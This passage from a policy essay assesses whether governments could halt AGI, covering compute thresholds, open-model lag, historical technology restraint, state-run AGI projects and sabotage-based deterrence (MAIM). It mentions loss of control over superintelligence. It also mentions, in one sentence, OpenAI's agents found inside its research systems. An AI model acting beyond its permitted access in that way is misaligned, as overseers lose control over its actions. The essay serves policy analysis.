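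The weights are even easier to move. Barnett puts the leading open models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. The developer also makes many copies during training, because it runs the model on many machines at once and regularly saves its progress. A company that discovered it had trained a dangerous model could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it. Barnett calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem". Rivals and the company's own government would have good reason to suspect that a copy remained.

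For this reason, Barnett wants governments to act before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model. Once someone has trained one, governments would have to monitor inference, which means finding and watching even small clusters. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), which Barnett wrote with two of the same colleagues, also concludes that controls on training matter less once dangerous models exist.

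Much depends on which models count as catastrophically dangerous. Barnett includes any model that could substantially help to develop a directly harmful one, or that someone could modify to do so. Current models may be close to meeting this definition. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI.

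Anthropic's researchers still used the models mostly as assistants. METR's index may also exaggerate the real improvement, because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. But if the finding is even roughly right, today's models already help build their successors. A government that applied Barnett's definition strictly might also have to monitor how people use existing models, which would make his regime cost far more than he suggests.

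### How fast a compute threshold erodes

A threshold assumes that dangerous capabilities need a lot of computing power, but the amount keeps falling as developers find better algorithms and training data. Researchers call this algorithmic progress. If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need

10^26 / r^t

after t years. The table applies this formula to four rates. The last column shows how long the largest unmonitored cluster in the draft treaty would take to do the amount of training in the second column. It assumes that each of the 16 H100s runs at half its maximum of about 10^15 FLOP per second.

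| Fall per year | FLOP needed after three years | Time until the need falls to 10^24 | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.2 years | 15 years |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^23 | 2.6 years | 22 months |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10^23 | 2 years | 5 months |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10^20 | 1.1 years | 16 hours |

The treaty's ban would cover this capability for about four years at the slowest rate and for little more than one at the fastest. At the fastest rate, by the third year anyone with half a million dollars of hardware could reproduce it overnight.

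Governments could respond by lowering the limits, but they could not keep doing so for long. Scher and colleagues calculate that, if training efficiency triples each year, the permitted size of an unmonitored cluster would also have to fall to a third each year. A limit of 16 chips would shrink to a single chip in about two and a half years. Barnett thinks controls on computing power would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model.

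Chips are also getting cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year. Together with a threefold annual gain from better algorithms, this cuts the cost of reaching a given capability by a factor of 3.9 a year. At that rate, matching the result of a $100 million training run would cost about $1.7 million in three years.

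### Why the estimates differ so widely

The lowest of these rates comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who looked at models from 2012 to 2023. They counted only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. The figure of six comes from the main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Ho also led. A more direct method in the same paper gave a median of about 10 and a range of 2 to 400, but the researchers called it quite unreliable.

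MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest rate. Aaron Scher examined models from 2023 to 2025 and included the later stages of training, such as teaching a model to reason at length before it answers. This explains part of the difference from Ho's figure. It also makes the two figures harder to compare, because developers of reasoning models have moved some of the computation from training to inference.

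Scher measured catch-up, or how quickly others can match an existing capability with less compute. Many readers take progress to mean progress at the frontier, or how much improved algorithms advance the best models. Catch-up can be much faster because followers can train on the leader's outputs. In an early example of this technique, a small language model called DistilBERT kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model.

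The data are also thin, since companies often keep their training compute secret. Scher grouped models by capability and fitted a line through the most efficient ones in each group. Most groups had only a few such models, and the estimated yearly efficiency gains ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold, with a median of 16 and a weighted average of roughly 60. Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a more extreme example. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and matched its performance with around a fifth of the compute. If efficiency improved fivefold every month, the gain over a year would be 5^12, or more than 240 million-fold.

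Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, challenged the MIRI result in the discussion below *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He thought it depended on two models, Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute inefficiently. Scher removed both and still got a weighted average of 44 and a median of 16. Shah withdrew that objection but still doubted the method because its results varied so much. He agreed that three was too low for catch-up. In one test case, he predicted a roughly 13-fold fall over the following year, which Scher also considered quite likely.

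A single yearly rate may be misleading because some improvements help large models much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. Ho reports that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, the gain is more than 20,000 times. For small models, the paper estimates that ten years of algorithmic progress brought a gain of perhaps only 20 times, less than the 32 times from faster hardware.

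This casts doubt on the table's bottom row, which extends a rate from larger models down to 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP. The paper has a similar weakness, because it extrapolates up by five orders of magnitude from experiments that used at most about 10^18 FLOP. Sudden advances add to the uncertainty. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut compute needs by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress at the usual rate.

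Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. Across that range, a capability that first needed 10^26 FLOP would need between 1.3 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^20 FLOP after three years. A ban at 10^24 FLOP would still work well at the higher of those two figures but would be useless at the lower one.

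Catch-up rates also probably exaggerate how quickly a halt would fail, because they reflect how cheaply followers can copy capabilities that somebody already has. If a halt stopped the leading developers, the capabilities of existing models would continue to get cheaper, but more dangerous capabilities that nobody had reached would still require original research. This weakens the case for using 60 as the rate at which a halt loses its effect and strengthens Barnett's case for stopping before a catastrophically dangerous model exists.

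### How long closed models stay ahead

Open-weight models show how quickly capabilities spread. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its capabilities index was eight points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated a lag of around three months.

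Open models' lag varies by skill. In cybersecurity, the leading open model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Public tests may also understate the lag. *How far behind are open models* compares them with private tests and finds that the private tests show a gap almost twice as large, so a measured lag of four months could be closer to eight.

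A government that discovers a serious danger in a new closed model may have only four to eight months before anyone can download a comparable model. That is enough time to repair some software, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, but probably not enough to pass a law. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year.

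A state could try to lengthen the lag by banning its developers from publishing weights, but the American and Chinese governments currently encourage publication. An American ban would also leave Chinese developers free to keep publishing theirs. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up after only around six months of a unilateral American pause.

### How slowly laws take effect

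Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers do not need annual independent audits until 1 January 2028. Illinois is the first American state to require such audits, and the delay gives companies time to prepare.

AI models could improve a lot in those 18 months. METR measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the time a human would need. If that length doubles every four months, it will grow about 23-fold before the audits begin. If the best models could complete a two-hour task when Pritzker signed the act, their successors could then complete a 45-hour one. If the length doubles every seven months instead, it will grow about sixfold.

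These figures extrapolate a trend that METR can no longer measure well. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that the capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports continued exponential growth on some capabilities but weaker results on work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

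The technology writer Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that data on how staff at OpenAI and Google actually use AI show much shorter tasks than the extrapolations imply. Inside OpenAI, the length of tasks that models could handle with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the METR trend predicted. The 23-fold figure is therefore a poor forecast of how much real work AI will do in 2028. The lag would matter even with sixfold growth, because the first auditors would be examining much more capable systems than legislators had in mind.

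The act's definition of a frontier model may also become outdated quickly. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the definition covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. If the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using about 1.9 × 10^25 by the time audits begin. The biggest developers would probably still exceed the threshold because they keep training larger models, but developers behind them could match the models of 2026 without being covered.

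Governments can act much faster than this, as the suspension of Claude Fable 5 showed, but that order was legally doubtful and did not restrict training. A legislature could give fast action a sound legal basis by authorising an agency in advance to lower the threshold or order a halt, but it would have to trust officials with a great deal of power.

### How much of the argument holds

Barnett has an obvious reason to conclude that time is running out, since he works for an institute that favours a halt and helped to write a treaty that might last for decades. His labels, such as "almost impossible", therefore warrant more caution than the facts behind them. Anyone can check the size of an open model's weights, and Ho, who doubts that AI research will soon accelerate explosively, believes algorithmic progress is faster than the threefold annual rate that earlier studies used.

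Few companies can make advanced AI chips, which is the strongest evidence against an imminent loss of control over training. Barnett agrees that this makes new production relatively easy to track, and he notes that new chipmaking processes have taken decades to mature. Some means of control could even improve, because engineers are working on devices that report a chip's location or distinguish training from inference. These devices are still at an early stage and have to withstand attempts by states to defeat them.

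Barnett also admits that nobody can identify a point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or which model will first be able to automate the research that leads to a dangerous one. He concludes that governments should act early, because a clear signal might come too late. But an argument without a date could have justified the same urgency in 2023 and could do so again in 2035. A government can't use it to judge how risky it would be to wait another year.

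The argument supports inexpensive precautions better than an immediate halt. Barnett recommends tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated, funding monitoring technology, requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities, and talking to China. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance it will want a halt in three years, and values a successful one at 100. If these measures raise the chance of success from 30% to 60%, they are worth 0.2 × 0.3 × 100, or 6, to that government. If it thinks there is only a 1% chance it will ever want a halt, they are worth 0.3, and even a modest programme of chip tracking might cost more than it is worth.

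## Technologies that states held back and technologies they did not

Precautions that keep a halt possible are worth taking only if a government would one day use them. One theory of history suggests that it would not. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe argues that military and economic competition selects for societies that adopt powerful technologies, whatever their members would prefer. Dafoe, who now leads frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, restated the argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours. If it holds without exception, a state that gives up AGI will eventually either adopt it anyway or lose out to a state that has.

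### How competition forces adoption

Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Many historians and sociologists of technology reject it. When they study how a particular machine was developed, they find people arguing over designs and making choices that could have gone another way. Dafoe accepts this account of individual decisions but thinks it explains much less about change over centuries, where trends such as the growth in civilisations' energy use look too regular to be anyone's choice.

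Dafoe argues that technology merely opens the door, and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". In his account, most groups are free to ignore a new technology until one group adopts it and becomes richer or stronger in war. Its neighbours must then adopt the technology too or lose resources to that group. Rulers who see this coming adopt it before anyone attacks them, so the pressure can work without a war.

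Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603. They gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. Historians disagree about how completely Japan gave up firearms, but for over two centuries it did little to develop modern weapons. In 1853, the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to come back with more. Fifteen years later the shogunate had fallen, and its successors were rapidly importing Western industry.

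The pressure builds faster when the advantage is larger. Suppose two equal economies grow by 2% a year until one adopts a technology that raises its growth to 3%. The adopter's economy will be twice as large as the other after about 71 years. If the technology instead raises growth to 12%, this will take less than seven and a half years.

Competition also puts less pressure on a country that is hard to attack. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, points out that Japan could fall so far behind only because it was an island. Dafoe agrees that military competition has declined a lot in modern times, although governments still act out of fear of losing ground to an adversary. The pressure begins only when somebody adopts the technology, so the theory allows for a joint halt if every serious rival abstains, though it suggests that one would be hard to maintain.

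Some in the AI industry go further than Dafoe. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, published an essay called "The future of AI is already written". That conclusion suits its business. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, rejects total determinism and argues that people can still influence which technologies arrive first. The belief that a technology is inevitable can also be self-fulfilling. Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, points out that in a trust dilemma, two rivals who each expect the other to rush will both rush.

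### Nuclear weapons

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons came before any rival of the United States had them. The American, British and Soviet foreign ministers discussed the subject in Moscow in December 1945, although the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* records that the Soviets put it last on a long agenda. In March 1946, the American Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the authority was meant to do advanced research itself because a body that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise a threat.

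Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946 as a choice "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2005). He had added punishments that no great power could veto, and the United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. It abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission voted in December, and the plan went no further. The Soviets tested their own bomb in August 1949.

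*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from this history. One concludes that the Soviets rejected the plan because they saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Another, *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), also blames the emerging Cold War, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. But it emphasises that between 1944 and 1951 influential people seriously considered giving up a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in existence. Dafoe's theory does not predict this. The episode suggests that a shock can briefly widen what governments are willing to discuss.

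Britain first tested a nuclear bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, the five states that had already tested a bomb kept their weapons. The other members promised never to acquire any and to accept inspections, in return for help with civilian nuclear power. According to the account Hatz summarises, the treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the weapons from spreading. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. Besides the original five, they are India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

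*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors one of the clearest precedents for governing advanced AI. They are a good precedent for limiting how many states have a technology but a poor one for a halt, because the treaty came 23 years after the first bomb and did not stop the leading nuclear states from building more bombs. The world's stock of warheads kept growing until 1986, when it reached about 70,000. A halt to AGI would have to bind the United States and China, which are in a similar position to the states that the treaty allowed to keep nuclear weapons.

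### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons in November 1969 without waiting for any other country. His government considered germs slow and unpredictable as weapons, and it already had nuclear ones. It also had reason to discourage a weapon that much poorer states could afford. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, but it has no inspectors.

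The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. From the mid-1970s it hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, and at its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Western governments began to understand the scale of the programme only after one of its leading scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

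In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, the researcher Rick Korzekwa writes that he can think of no better example than the Soviet program of a government secretly doing something most people consider unethical. The American decision fits Dafoe's theory easily, since the United States gave up a weapon it hardly needed. The Soviet decision is a worse sign for agreements about AI, because a great power broke a treaty to keep a weapon of doubtful military value. Some of the program's scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Without inspectors, neither side could prove that it was complying.

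### Strong encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon under its export rules. Companies could generally sell software abroad only if it used short keys, typically 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. Each extra bit doubles that number, so the 128-bit keys available to Americans have about 3 × 10^26 times as many. In August 1995, the French researcher Damien Doligez found a 40-bit key in eight days by trying possible keys on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

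The US government had little hope of keeping strong encryption inside the country. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case. Foreign companies could sell products that their American competitors could not export, and online shops needed secure payments. American courts had also begun to treat code as speech. In January 2000, the Clinton administration let companies export strong encryption to most buyers after a single review.

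Of the four technologies, encryption fits Dafoe's theory best, though the pressure was commercial rather than military. Export controls kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products for several years. They also did lasting damage, because developers left the weak export versions in their software. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could still trick many websites into using this weaker encryption.

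### Human germline editing

Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so any resulting children can pass the change on to their own children. It became much easier after 2012, when scientists adapted a bacterial defence system called CRISPR into a cheap editing tool. Biologists had shown restraint before, in 1974, when leading researchers asked colleagues to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. The work resumed under safety rules within about two years. Most governments have been stricter about edited babies. In a 2020 survey by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues, 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited pregnancies from edited embryos, and none explicitly allowed them.

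In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child from an edited embryo was born later. Scientists around the world condemned him, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019, and China later made such experiments a crime. By the end of 2025, nobody had confirmed another birth from an edited embryo, although at least two American start-ups had announced plans that year for research on embryo editing.

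States give up little by not editing human embryos. Couples at risk of passing on an inherited disease can usually avoid it by having embryos tested, and a government that wanted more intelligent soldiers would have to wait twenty years for the edited children to grow up. A single breach of the ban also did limited harm. Korzekwa warns that AI may be different, because the risk from a nuclear power programme grows with the number of plants, whereas one powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. A ban on such systems could therefore end in disaster even if it failed as rarely as the ban on edited babies.

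### Where frontier AI fits

The table compares the four technologies with frontier AI at the end of 2026. The entries are rough judgements.

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Strong encryption | Germline editing | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors able to build it | Dozens of states | Most states, some groups | Any good programmer | Many fertility laboratories | About a dozen companies |
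| Visibility | High | Low | Very low | Low until a birth | High for data centres, low for what they do |
| Physical choke points | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Few | None | Few | Advanced chips |
| Gain from being first | Large for a few years | Small | Small | Small | Possibly very large |
| Cost of abstaining | High without a protector | Low | High | Low | High for the leaders |

AI looks easier to restrain than any of the other four technologies, judging by the number of builders. Only about a dozen companies, nearly all American or Chinese, can train models near the frontier. But many more can run a model once it is published, and falling training costs will let others train one as capable.

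Inspectors can find a large data centre about as easily as a nuclear power plant, but Korzekwa points out that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine.

AI depends on chips roughly as a bomb depends on enriched uranium, which is why Barnett would gather them in monitored data centres. But hospitals, banks and universities all have good reasons to want AI chips, whereas few people need weapons-grade uranium. And once someone has trained a model, people can copy its weights across borders as easily as they did PGP.

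*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* similarly argues that regulators can prevent innovation much more easily than they can stop the spread of something that already exists, because innovation depends on many favourable conditions and countries that flout international norms seldom attract it. This is a good reason to act before a dangerous model exists, but it is less reassuring about China, which already has several capable developers.

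Researchers disagree about how much a state would gain from being first in AI, and the formal models of a race differ on this too. AI's place in the table reflects what some officials believe and the possibility that they are right. The nuclear case suggests some caution, since the American monopoly lasted only four years and did not let the United States dictate terms to the Soviet Union.

Countries without a frontier developer would lose only profits and some independence by abstaining from AGI development, because they could still buy access. The United States would give up the industry behind much of its recent growth in investment, and both leading powers would expect to fall behind militarily. Of the four technologies, encryption is the closest match to AGI, though much less was at stake, and controls on it lasted about a decade after PGP appeared.

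### The technologies nobody built

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that restraint is more common than most people suppose. Famous cases may give a misleading picture because people remember the weapons that states built. States have undertaken or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Only ten states have ever built a bomb, including South Africa, which later dismantled its arsenal, so between 68% and 74% of these programmes have not produced one.

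Maas adds many less familiar examples. Edward Teller planned a bomb of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned weapons that would have spread radioactive dust. In the early 1990s, DARPA gave up a ten-year effort to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, though many still need proper investigation.

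A sceptic can reply that most of these technologies promised much less than AGI does. Radioactive dust offered an army little that ordinary bombs did not. A 10-gigaton bomb has no sensible target, and the project that DARPA dropped had disappointing results. Dafoe is also wary of stories about missed alternatives, since he thinks people often just took the more practical route.

Maas anticipates part of this reply. He argues that once a state has abandoned a technology, people too readily assume it would never have worked. The sceptic's argument also becomes circular if it assumes that every abandoned technology must have been unattractive, because then no example can count against it. A fairer test is whether decision-makers at the time thought they were giving up something valuable. Taiwan and South Korea pass this test, since both had dangerous neighbours and began work on nuclear weapons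 before stopping. But they stopped under pressure from the United States, which also helped to protect them, and neither the United States nor China has a protector that could make giving up AGI feel safe.

AI Impacts has looked for restraint where the gains were large. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to profit from a technology but held back out of concern for harm to others. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied three cases in detail:

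- Geoengineering, or deliberately cooling the climate, might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for $1 billion to $10 billion. Opposition from climate scientists and campaigners has prevented most of the necessary experiments.
- Many countries have blocked or restricted nuclear power, sometimes at a cost of tens of billions of dollars a year. American safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build.
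- Trials that deliberately infected volunteers might have delivered covid vaccines more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of lives. The first such trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

These sums are comparable to what AI companies spend. They weaken the claim that people never turn down a technology worth hundreds of billions. However, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists biological weapons and human genetic engineering only as plausible cases that AI Impacts has not investigated.

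Korzekwa thinks the biggest reason for doubt is that the benefits would have gone to the public. Pfizer could not have charged for every life that an earlier vaccine saved, and no oil company could collect the trillions from a cooler climate. He expects AI's value to be easier to capture. In 2023, he estimated annual AI funding at around $100 billion. Three American companies alone planned to invest about five times that in 2026, so investors evidently share his expectation.

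The methods that held these technologies back may also work less well on AI. Regulators tend to be cautious because they get the blame when something they approved goes wrong and little credit when it goes well, but no American agency has the power to approve or refuse a frontier model. Scientists could keep geoengineering off the agenda because the field was tiny. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers on it grew more than twentyfold in two years. Too many people already work on AI for a few editors to hold it back. Restrictions on nuclear plants slowed the technology because builders had fewer chances to learn how to make them cheaply, but a developer barred from selling an AI model could still use it inside the company to build the next one.

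Maas reaches a similar conclusion from his own cases. States more often held back on their own when a project was long and uncertain with nothing to sell along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. AI companies sell each new model within months and compete with one another, so public dislike is the only one of these conditions that could help much, and most Americans already think AI is developing too fast. Carlsmith thinks political will might change dramatically as AI transforms daily life, and he sees many precedents for enormous collective efforts once people want them.

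Public opposition has stopped profitable technologies before. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy closed its reactors. It has since imported much of its electricity, a large part of it from French nuclear plants.

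## State-run projects, deterrence and verified agreements

Voters can make their own government give up a technology, as Italians did with nuclear power, but they have no say over what a rival country builds. Writers on AI policy have suggested three ways to respond. A government could take over AGI development and try to finish first. It could threaten to sabotage the AGI project of any country that gets too close. Or it could agree with its rivals to stop, provided each side can check the others. A state-run project mainly addresses worries about control at home, while the other two are meant to stop development abroad.

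### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The best-known official proposal came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan advisory body. It recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI (quoted in Katzke and Futerman).

The commission wanted less government control than the comparison implies. It proposed long-term contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and top priority for their orders under the Defense Production Act. In a fully state-run project, the government would own the weights, choose what to train and decide who may use the result. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes an extreme version in which the government sends top researchers and AI chips to a compound in the American desert.

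A government would add little money to AGI development, but it could add secrecy and a chain of command. Hendrycks and colleagues put the cost of the original Manhattan Project at 0.4% of American GDP, and Amazon, Alphabet and Meta alone planned to invest about four times that share in 2026. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that no start-up could handle superintelligence, and he expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Company security is too weak to keep out a determined foreign state, whereas a military project could vet its staff and isolate its computers. It could also merge laboratories that now hurry to release models within days of one another.

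Ownership would remove the legal obstacles to a halt as well. A president who wants Anthropic to stop training has to rely on a strained reading of a statute and may lose in court, but he can order a government laboratory to stop. This would help a state that fears losing power to a company. But ownership doesn't let the state stop developers abroad, and it may well lead foreign governments to speed up their own projects.

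Katzke and Futerman think a state would have to get past three barriers to win such a race: war with another great power, loss of control over the AI, and a dangerous concentration of power at home.

Katzke and Futerman first argue that racing to build superintelligence risks war. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival would see the project as a threat to its existence. The racing state could avoid a serious risk of war in only three situations. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but the case for racing assumes that they do. It might keep the project secret, which is hardly possible at the scale required. Or its rivals might believe they could still win, in which case the racing state cannot be confident of victory either. A frightened rival would have to attack before the system was finished. They suggest that it might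 use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories, and hope to keep the war limited.

A state that escapes attack must still control the AI it has built. Superintelligence would give the state a decisive advantage only if it improved extremely fast, because other countries could keep up with gradual progress. But faster improvement leaves engineers less time to find out whether they can control the system, and a race shortens that time further.

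The last problem is that a successful project would give the officials in charge a system that could overpower foreign armies, and nothing would stop them from using it at home. Because they would have developed it quickly and in secret, Congress and the courts would have had little chance to set limits. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a successful American project would probably undermine the democracy it was meant to defend. This outcome is more plausible if AI replaces soldiers and officials.

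If a state had an 80% chance of getting past each barrier, its chance of getting past all three would be 0.8^3, or about 51%. With a 90% chance at each barrier, it would be about 73%. In practice, the chances would affect one another. For example, a government that rushed to finish before its rival could attack would spend less time on safety.

Katzke and Futerman address people who want to race because they expect the winner to dominate, and their argument works well against that view. If James Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, a rival has less reason to attack a US superintelligence project, but the United States also has less reason to start one. The argument is weaker against a government that wants AGI for economic growth. They accept that a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence, and they expect a superintelligence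 project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That expectation was more convincing in 2024 than it is now, because American companies sell their most capable models to ordinary customers, and the same data centres could train a superintelligence.

Other critics have questioned whether a single project would achieve its own aims. In a December 2024 essay for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar, who wrote about AI-enabled coups, and the philosopher William MacAskill were unsure whether merging the Western laboratories would slow the race or improve security. They tentatively opposed it because they thought it would concentrate too much power. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that satellites could easily see the desert compound and that a large fraction of the top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. A government that excluded them for security reasons would lose much of the talent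 it was trying to gather.

No government has publicly begun a project to build AGI. The Trump administration compares its Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but the mission is meant to advance scientific research in general.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former CEO of Google) and Alexandr Wang (now Meta's chief AI officer) reject a Manhattan Project for AI because they expect China to sabotage it. They base their own strategy on the same expectation and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds.

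Their ladder of escalation has five rungs:

1. Spies read a developer's internal messages and break into its staff's devices.
2. Saboteurs secretly steal weights, degrade training runs or make chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres or their power plants, or delete code.
4. Armed forces physically strike data centres or power plants.
5. The state attacks many data centres at once or threatens targets unrelated to AI.

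A state would escalate only as far as it had to. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes are probably unnecessary, because training runs are so complicated that sabotage can look like an ordinary bug. They also think defence is impractical. A developer could put its data centre deep underground, but building it would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and a rival could attack during construction.

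A state that wants development stopped everywhere can order only its own companies to stop, but deterrence lets it act against laboratories abroad without their government's consent. If its spies and hackers were good enough, the state could stop alone and still prevent its rival from winning, without having to trust the rival or wait for a treaty.

Deterrence raises the risk of war. The hypothetical state in the opening illustration valued a world without AGI at 50, a continued race at 8 and uncontrolled AGI at −200. If it expects deterrence to end either in no AGI or in a war over AI as bad as uncontrolled AGI, deterrence must succeed at least 83% of the time to be better than racing.

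Critics doubt that deterrence would hold so often. In August 2025 the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in the magazine AI Frontiers that states cannot observe one another's progress nearly as reliably as MAIM requires. States can count data centres by satellite, but they cannot detect a better algorithm that way. Hendrycks and colleagues had already answered part of this objection, writing that a state needs only one undisclosed flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, the messaging software, to spy on most AI companies.

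The events of 2026 support both sides. OpenAI took days to notice its own agents inside its research systems, so a foreign intelligence service could probably get in too. But understanding what a laboratory has achieved is harder than reading its messages. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could only roughly estimate how much the company's progress had sped up, so a spy with stolen messages would be unlikely to do better.

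Such uncertainty matters because a dangerous project is rare in any given year. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of starting one this year, and an intelligence service would detect it 80% of the time but raise a false alarm in 10% of harmless years. The chance of a correct alarm is then 4%, and the chance of a false one is 9.5%. About seven in ten alarms would be false, so a state that attacked after every alarm would mostly hit ordinary research.

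The red line is also vague. Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about an "intelligence recursion", in which a large population of AI systems designs the next generation without people. Developers are likely to approach that point gradually, and Anthropic's researchers already use AI to speed up their work. If the rival attacks at this stage, its target is doing what every leading company does, but if it waits until people have left the process entirely, it may have only weeks to act. David Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, proposed in 2025 that states set the line earlier and tie it to something they can observe.

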